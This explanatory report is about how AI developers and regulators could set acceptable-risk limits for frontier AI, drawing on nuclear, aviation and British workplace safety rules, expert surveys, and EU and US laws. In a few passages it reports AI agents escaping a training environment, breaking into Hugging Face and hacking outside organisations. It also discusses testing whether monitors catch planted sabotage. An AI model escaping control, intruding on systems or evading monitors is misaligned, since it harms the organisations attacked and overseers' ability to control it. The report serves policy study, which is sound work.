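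The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Under its 1986 policy statement, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or to local people's risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the goal for accidents comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. According to *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

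Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, dates from the certification of Concorde, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British regulators assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

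The aviation limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, and the total for the whole aircraft can be much higher. The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It warns that meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

| Field | Harm | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
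| British workplaces | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British major industrial sites | One accident killing at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US nuclear plants | Accidental death of a nearby resident | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| US nuclear plants | Death from cancer among people living nearby | About 1 in 500,000 a year |
| Civil aviation | Each kind of catastrophic system failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

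### As low as reasonably practicable

For risks in HSE's middle band, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far too much for what it achieves. The test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner could refuse a measure only if the money, time and trouble it required were in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove.

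Suppose an AI company could spend $5 million a year on a filter that halves a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people. The filter would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year. If the company values each prevented death at $10 million, the benefit is $500,000 a year, a tenth of the cost, and the company could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If the event would instead kill a million people, the benefit is $500 million a year, and the company would clearly have to install the filter. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but it expects operators to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is higher.

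HSE also doesn't let companies refuse a measure because they are short of money, or assume that a practice is good enough because everyone in the industry follows it. An AI company under this rule couldn't defend a weak filter by pointing to equally weak filters elsewhere. If several options pass the cost test, a company must choose the one that leaves the least risk.

This rule would suit AI safeguards well, because a company can often tell that one safeguard is better than another without knowing the total risk. But the company would still need a rough estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents, to compare with its cost. Without an upper limit on risk, the rule would also let a company run a very large risk if nobody knew an affordable way to reduce it.

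### Applying the limits to AI

HSE's limit for members of the public, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, can't simply be applied to a product with worldwide effects. Among 10,000 people living near a chemical plant, that risk means one expected death a year, but among eight billion people it means 800,000. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million would mean 8,000. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total.

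HSE's limit on accidents with many deaths is a better starting point. It is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths. The hypothetical limit used earlier, 1 in 10,000 a year for an event killing at least 1,000 people, would be ten times too high by this standard.

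But HSE devised its figure for a single industrial site, and an AI company has no obvious equivalent. The "site" could be one model, one company or the whole industry. HSE also warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam. In its document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, HSE explains that limits aren't precisely the same in every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

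Regulators in these fields also know more about what they regulate. British officials could base Concorde's limit on an accident rate, but nobody has such a rate for AI catastrophes. An explosion at a chemical plant can damage only a limited area, but a pathogen or an AI system outside human control might spread worldwide. A nuclear operator needs a licence, and HSE can reject a plant's safety case or stop further work, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own safety cases.

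However, aviation regulators don't rely only on their famous one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate how likely pilots are to make mistakes. It also exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the limit, because too many factors affect an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. For new systems without adequate data, it wants extra caution in the analysis or the design. AI regulators could likewise set numerical limits where the data are good and require safeguards elsewhere.

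### A risk of one per cent a year

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying that way would also be about 1 per cent.

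That risk is 100 times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. HSE puts the average person's risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so AI would roughly double it. Extending the curve for accidents with many deaths to eight billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. That figure is too far from HSE's evidence to take seriously as a limit, but the comparison with HSE's limits for individual risk doesn't depend on it.

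Even if Hubinger's estimate were 50 times too high, the risk would still be twice the limit for the public. If the head of safety at a chemical company gave an estimate like Hubinger's for the people living near its plant, HSE's framework would rule out the plant unless the company reduced the risk or had exceptional reasons to continue.

The comparison has several problems, though. Hubinger gave a personal judgement, without the kind of analysis a regulator would demand, and didn't say how much of the risk came from Anthropic or any particular model. The risk probably shouldn't be spread evenly over the decade either, since Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. If the whole 10 per cent fell in the second half of the decade, the yearly risk would be close to zero now and about 2 per cent later. A regulator who looked only at this year's models might find nothing to forbid, even while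 companies were building towards an unacceptable risk.

Some staff estimates are too vague to compare with any limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure is higher than Hubinger's, but it has no time period and could include outcomes far less severe than extinction.

### Benefits, absolute limits and consent

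Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of a rule for acceptable risk can reflect an ethical view, which people rarely state. One common view is that a risk is acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. OpenAI's leaders argue that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping find treatments for diseases, so delay also harms people.

Suppose advanced AI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. Delaying it by a year would then mean 30 million more deaths. But if safety work during that year lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million expected lives among people alive today. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. People who agree on the value of a life can still disagree about whether to wait, because they differ on how much another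 year would reduce the risk. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting.

HSE objects that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk. With large enough benefits, it could justify exposing a few people to almost certain death. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Many people think this about human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or receive compensation.

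An absolute limit, like a ban on a scenario, would rule out every capable model if taken literally, so it has to apply to something a company can control. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is a good example because engineers can check it without knowing the exact probability of each failure. An AI company could similarly promise never to run a model if the failure of any one safeguard could lead to a catastrophe. The company would then have to show that its safeguards don't share a weakness.

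Consent helps to explain why HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. Workers know something about the danger, receive wages for it and can, at least in principle, leave. People living near a plant receive less in return. An AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI and have no way to escape the risk. Eight billion people can't each give consent, so the nearest substitute is a decision by institutions that answer to them, as ministers answered to Parliament over Canvey Island, although this would cover only one country's citizens.

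Fairness can also require stricter limits for some groups. Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An average risk across the population would hide a danger concentrated on, say, people in countries with weak health systems.

### Would restraint only help a rival?

AI companies often argue that if they hold back, a less careful developer will take the lead. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made an early version of this argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The cost of building it was falling and more groups were trying, so they thought stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might not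 work.

Whether this justifies continuing depends on what the careful company changes by taking part. Suppose its models would create a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 2 per cent risk. If the careful company stays out, the total is 2 per cent. If it joins in and the rival carries on as before, the total is about 3 per cent. Joining reduces the danger only if it removes more than half of the rival's risk, for instance by winning its customers or by developing safeguards that the rival then adopts. A company that makes this argument should therefore explain how its presence reduces the rival's risk, not just show that it is safer than the rival.

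The argument also doesn't justify the risk itself. If two companies each continue only because the other does, both may want a limit that applies to them equally. The clauses about competitors in several frameworks don't set such a limit, because they make one company's safeguards depend on another's behaviour.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI now uses the same worry about rivals to argue for common rules. In September, its chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

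Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

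Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this. That is close to an absolute limit, and a marked change from the 2023 argument that stopping would be too risky. They say restraint hurts a company that acts alone, and cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

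OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score based on how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November, so it too can miss abilities that a model gains from later training. It also doesn't compare the model with people, although the proposed limits are relative to people. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

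OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, since most other safeguards for advanced models depend on noticing when something goes wrong. But the proposal doesn't define the threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Constantin notes that it also doesn't establish who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

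Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the first principle for now, because its limit has no specified value and can rise over time, so it doesn't forbid anything. It is too harsh on the second principle, which would require developers to prove that their safeguards work before continuing.

A usable first threshold might read: "Before training a model with a perplexity below a stated score on an agreed text, a developer must let an outside laboratory plant 1,000 acts of sabotage in its existing models' work. If the developer's monitors miss more than ten, the developer may not start training." These figures are invented and developers could argue about each one, but they would know when to stop. Like xAI's answer-rate limit, though, this threshold would limit only how often a safeguard fails.

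OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's leaders thought people should decide the limits of AI systems democratically. Neither statement included a procedure for finding out what society wants.

### What experts and the public want

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on how experts would set limits. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered 13 questions, including what thresholds should measure, who should set them, how to justify them and what should happen when a model exceeds one.

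| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
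| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were therefore most opposed to the arrangement that produced most of the published frameworks. They also rejected the idea that companies should set thresholds for now and governments should take over later.

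The experts agreed less about how to choose a level of risk. They mildly supported using expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis, rating each at about 0.6. They agreed slightly more strongly (0.82) that other industries' limits may not apply to AI. These views are compatible if those limits are only a starting point. The experts were neutral about basing limits on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving.

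They supported HSE's structure, with an upper limit (1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and a duty to reduce risks between the two unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). But they were neutral (0.00) about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. They preferred that exceeding a threshold lead to closer scrutiny (1.49).

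Private-sector experts were less supportive than other participants of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (averaging −0.08 against 0.70) and of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the overall averages mostly reflect other participants' views.

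Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation from July to October 2024, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Participants had to find the consultation online and write answers to open questions, so they can't represent the public. The expert sample came largely from the OECD's network, and more than 60 per cent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. The researchers acknowledge that by asking so many questions about thresholds, they may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey covered how to set limits, but not what probability of disaster would be acceptable.

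Larger polls show that the American public favours caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In another 2025 poll, by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of 2,000 adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of questions may be biased. A regulator could not derive a numerical risk threshold from either result, since "proven safe" could mean a risk of one in a thousand to one person and one in a billion to another.

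### Who should decide?

A company's executives know most about its models and can act fastest, but they gain from a release while other people bear most of the risk. This is the conflict of interest that worried the experts. A board is less involved in the release schedule and can overrule the executives, but its members usually answer to the company or its investors. Boards are well placed to set a limit stricter than the public one, but they have no mandate to decide how much danger people outside the company should accept.

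An industry body could set one limit for all its members, which would weaken the argument about losing the lead. But its members would share an interest in a lax limit, and a developer that disliked the rules could decline to join. An industry body is more useful for agreeing on how to run tests than for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk honestly, and they can charge careless companies more. This could work well for common harms such as data theft, but it works badly for catastrophes. No insurance could compensate anyone for extinction, and an insurer's loss from any disaster stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays up to $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $200 billion.

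Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can bind every developer in its country, demand evidence that companies keep from the public, and stop a project. But it may lack expertise, may come to depend on the companies it oversees, and has no power over developers abroad. For risks that cross borders, countries would need to agree on a limit or at least recognise each other's checks.

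A citizens' panel, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it before voting, could help with the part of the decision that isn't technical. Expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths would justify a faster cure for cancer. Some participants in the Oxford study cautioned that the public often lacks the knowledge to contribute meaningfully, and the experts rated public input lower (0.66) than input from academics (1.43) or companies (1.12). But a panel could weigh deaths against a faster cure if experts first explained what each option would probably lead to.

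These groups can therefore divide the work. Elected governments should set the limit on risk, after hearing from a panel of citizens and from the companies. Technical experts can then translate that limit into capability thresholds and safeguard standards. The company would have to prove that its model meets them, and accredited outsiders can check. Governments have not yet set such a limit for AI, and existing laws mostly leave the level to developers. Until they do, a developer can publish the limit it uses and invite outsiders to challenge it, so that people at least know what risk it is accepting on their behalf.

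## Which public guides, standards and laws can a developer use?

A developer that wants to publish the risk it accepts can take most of the structure from existing documents. Risk managers in government and banking have written guides to stating risk appetite, and AI researchers and companies have written guides to thresholds. The European Union, California and New York have laws on what a framework must cover. Nearly all of these texts are free, but none specifies what probability of disaster is acceptable.

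### General risk management

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the second edition of ISO 31000, its general guide to risk management, in 2018. An organisation that follows it first sets risk criteria, which define how much and what kind of risk it may take. It then identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria, treats those that are too high and monitors the results. To set the criteria, it has to decide how to measure likelihood and consequences, over what period, and how to combine several risks. AI companies' frameworks leave most of these questions open, so a developer could use them as a checklist, though ISO 31000 leaves the answers to the organisation. ISO charges for the full text and for ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the same process to AI.

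The UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note*, written for departments in 2021, is free and more practical. It has a five-step scale (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) with sample descriptions for types of risk such as security, finance and reputation. A department chooses the level of risk it aims for and the highest level it will accept. An AI developer might be "open" to commercial risk but "averse" to severe harm to the public. Its staff would then know to put safety ahead of a release date when the two conflict, but they wouldn't know what probability of severe harm counts as "averse".

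Banks have more detailed guidance. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published its free *Principles for an Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in 2013. Under these principles, a bank states in words and numbers how much risk it will accept in total, then divides that total into limits for each part of the business. The board approves the statement, the chief executive and chief risk officer put it into practice, and internal auditors check the results.

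AI companies have adopted little of this division of duties. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published frameworks a median score of 0 per cent for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent and no other company scored above 25. Seven of the twelve scored 0 per cent for involving internal auditors. Companies could close these gaps quickly, because appointing a risk officer doesn't require advances in the science of AI risk.

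All three guides define risk by its effect on the organisation's own objectives. Banks, for instance, measure it against their earnings and capital. An AI developer would have to change this definition because, like an insurer, it can lose only a limited amount however much harm a disaster does. Its risk appetite statement should therefore cover harm to everyone.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers harm to people outside the organisation. It is free and voluntary, and it divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Organisations that follow it set and document their own risk tolerance, which NIST doesn't prescribe because it depends on the context and changes over time. NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage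 those risks "sufficiently". OpenAI's framework also uses that word, and neither document defines it.

### Guides written for AI developers

In a free paper from February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum says it prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds for now because accident data is scarce, AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and AI interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. It adds that setting a risk threshold involves difficult value judgements that many groups should discuss together. The Forum expects risk thresholds to become more useful if risk estimates improve.

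The political reason is weak, because a company makes that value judgement whenever it releases a model. The public could discuss the judgement more easily if the company published a provisional figure.

Meta tests a model against a list of catastrophic scenarios, which the same paper calls an "outcome-based" threshold. Unlike test scores, which soon go out of date, the list can stay the same as models change. But as with any forbidden scenario, the developer still has to decide what probability of an outcome is acceptable.

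In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a longer free guide, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. It explains that once a model has crossed a capability threshold, companies usually apply a second threshold to determine whether it is safe enough to train further or release with safeguards. Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and OpenAI whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company decides how much risk to accept when it sets this second threshold, but none of these three phrases specifies an amount.

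The June guide is most useful for choosing a baseline. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one allows "risk creep", in which small additions build up. Its members had made different choices by mid-2025:

- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards.
- Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, including models with public weights.
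- Meta looked for outcomes that existing resources, including other frontier models, could not already produce.
- Amazon looked for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools.
- Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The Forum suggests that each developer could commit to safeguards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This would discourage developers from using weaker safeguards than their rivals. But if safeguards weakened across the industry, each developer could weaken its own without breaking its commitment.

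The Forum's guide also contains a definition of catastrophe that a developer could use. It comes from Britain's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The Forum leaves the acceptable probability of such an event to public debate and "appropriate governance structures".

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the Seoul commitments with a free paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They recommend thresholds in eight areas, including several that company frameworks mostly omit, such as discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They advise developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because the purpose is to prevent intolerable harm and data will remain limited while AI changes quickly. A developer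 can take threshold wording and principles from the paper but still has to choose its overall risk tolerance.

METR's free comparison of company frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a good source of existing wording. It describes the policies without scoring them, so a developer that wants to know which wording is strongest should also read the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

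METR (2025) also offers a template for a whole framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. The template is in the public domain, so any company may copy it. An older version includes sample wording for an unacceptable level of risk. In the sample, the company judges whether a risk is unacceptable from its test results, its analysis of threats, the scale and probability of harm, and "appropriate safety margins". These are sensible things to consider, but the sample doesn't specify what result would make a risk unacceptable, so a company that copied it unchanged would still have no defined limit.

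### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. A developer can follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, or show that it complies with the Act in another way. The Code's relevant chapter is free on the Commission's website and in a web edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

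Developers that sign the Code must write down how they will decide whether each risk is acceptable. They do this mainly by defining risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A tier may also include other measures, such as how a model tends to behave or an estimate of risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria, but not for the main risks that the Code names.

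The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain the assumptions behind it. If a company kept reaching tiers years earlier than forecast, that would show that its planning was unreliable.

Before release, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The Code allows percentages and amounts in euros, but also a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A developer can therefore comply without giving a numerical probability.

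The developer then compares the estimate with its criteria and allows a safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate" and must account for the improvements, testing errors and safeguard failures that Ziosi and colleagues describe. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments. If a developer's last three assessments underestimated its models, it should use a larger margin, although the Code doesn't specify how much larger.

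The strongest requirement is that developers justify the risks they accept. A developer must explain in its framework why its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Before releasing a model, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the model's risks, gives details of the safety margin and explains how the company made its decision. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its argument fails if outside testers can get past its filters with less than 100 hours of work.

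A developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, then repeat the assessment.

As CSET observed, the developer still chooses the level of risk, so two developers with the same risk estimate could make opposite decisions and both comply with the Code. But the AI Office can question a developer's justification, and if it rejected enough weak ones, developers would gradually learn how much risk it would allow.

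The AI Office will also have to decide what counts as "measurable". One tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still depends on "meaningful" help to novices. If the AI Office accepts that wording, other developers will have little reason to be more exact.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher figure applies, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

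The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit when they finished in 2025. They expected the strictest duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but 36 people would still struggle to check the evidence behind every report from that many companies.

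The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who want the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims. They point out that the most demanding duties currently depend on developers' own declarations.

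Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

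These cases could be hard to win. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But the Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, and a company might argue that the Act doesn't cover an experimental model it never offered for sale. If that argument succeeded, the Code's rules on acceptable risk would have much less force during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

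### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of models. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, according to CalMatters' bill summary, so guides such as NIST's and ISO's have some legal relevance.

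SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute substantially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model evading its developer's or user's control, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Any developer can reuse this clear definition of the harm. But SB 53 doesn't specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to be "material", and it sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

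Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's *SB 53* makes those summaries confidential, so the public can't see how a company judged the risk from a model it has not released.

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53's penalties, as described in Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation before the bill passed, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They also weakened the ban on false or misleading statements by exempting those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

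New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that made it similar to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

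The version that New York's legislature first passed came much closer to limiting risk. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but developers would no longer have been the only judges. The amendments removed the ban and adopted California's definition of harm.

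| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Size of harm | No number of deaths or amount of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Who chooses the acceptable risk | The developer, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
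| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The texts of all three laws are free to read. Members of the US Congress have also made three major proposals that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none is law.

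### Do fines encourage precise promises?

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely, because it is easier to punish a company that misses a 90-day deadline than one that promised only "timely" testing.

The fine itself is a weak incentive, because $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A public finding that the company broke its safety rules would probably cost it more, through lost customers or lawsuits. But the risk of such a finding also gives the company a reason to avoid promises if breaking them would be obvious.

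Much of the vague wording in today's frameworks is older than the laws, so fines can't explain most of it. A company can also respond to legal risk by dividing its promises between documents. OpenAI (2026) presents its Frontier Governance Framework as a document for "specific regulatory obligations", while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If California's Attorney General treated only the Frontier Governance Framework as the one OpenAI must obey, OpenAI might face no fine for breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework. The division could still be useful if it let a company try stricter rules that its lawyers would otherwise remove.

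The EU's approach gives companies more reason to be precise. A developer that relies on the Code has to write measurable tiers and justify them, so vague wording can be a failure to comply. The possible fine is also far larger. But this works only if the AI Office is willing to reject vague frameworks and has enough staff to examine the wording closely.

American states could encourage companies to make precise commitments without setting an acceptable level of risk. They could require every capability threshold to specify the actor, task, baseline, size of effect, evidence and response. They could also reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports breaking a precise commitment, as Anthropic did when it missed a testing deadline. Finally, they could adopt a rule from contract law, where courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. OpenAI would then have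 a good reason to define "meaningful" itself rather than leave the definition to a prosecutor.

### A template for a risk appetite statement

A developer can adapt this template by replacing the words in italics.

| Line of the statement | Resources that help | What no resource supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "This statement covers *models* during training, testing, internal use and release, and after any theft of their weights." | EU Code, SB 53 | Nothing essential |
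| "We are *averse* to severe harm to the public and *open* to commercial risk." | UK guidance | How to choose between safety and other aims in a close case |
| "Severe harm means one event that causes at least *number* deaths or *amount* in damage." | SB 53 for a lower figure, Britain's National Risk Register for a higher one | Which figure to use |
| "The yearly chance that all our models together cause such an event will stay below *1 in N*." | None | The number itself |
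| "This is *share* of the limit we assume for the whole industry." | None | The industry's limit and the company's fair share |
| "We measure *total risk*, or *risk added to the tools of a given year*." | Frontier Model Forum on baselines | Which baseline to use |
| "A model crosses our threshold if *actor* can do *task* with *size of effect* more success than with *baseline*." | EU Code, Berkeley paper, METR's comparison and template | The size of effect |
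| "Safeguards must then remove at least *percentage* of the added risk." | The procedure of Campos and colleagues | The percentage, which depends on the risk limit |
| "We will combine the estimates of *number* independent experts by *method*." | ISO 31000 and EU Code on estimating risk | The method for settling disagreements |
| "We will plan for a risk *number* times lower than our limit." | EU Code on what the margin must cover | The size of the margin |
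| "If we exceed the limit, we will *restrict, withdraw or stop training* the model within *time*." | EU Code | The deadline |
| "Only *the board* may approve an exception, after advice from *the chief risk officer*." | Financial Stability Board | When an exception is justified |
| "We will review this statement every *period*, and publish every change with our reasons." | ISO 31000, EU Code, SB 53 | How often to review it as AI speeds up |

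The yearly probability is the hardest line to fill in, because the guides and laws leave it to the developer or to public debate. Limits from other industries, such as HSE's for major industrial accidents, are only a starting point. A developer could take one of these limits, explain why its own should be stricter or looser, and reuse that explanation in the justification it must give the AI Office.

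If the company's leaders can't agree on a figure, they could write "not yet decided" on that line, with the name of the person responsible and a date for the decision. This would look worse than leaving the line out, but readers would know that the company was releasing models before deciding how much risk was too much.
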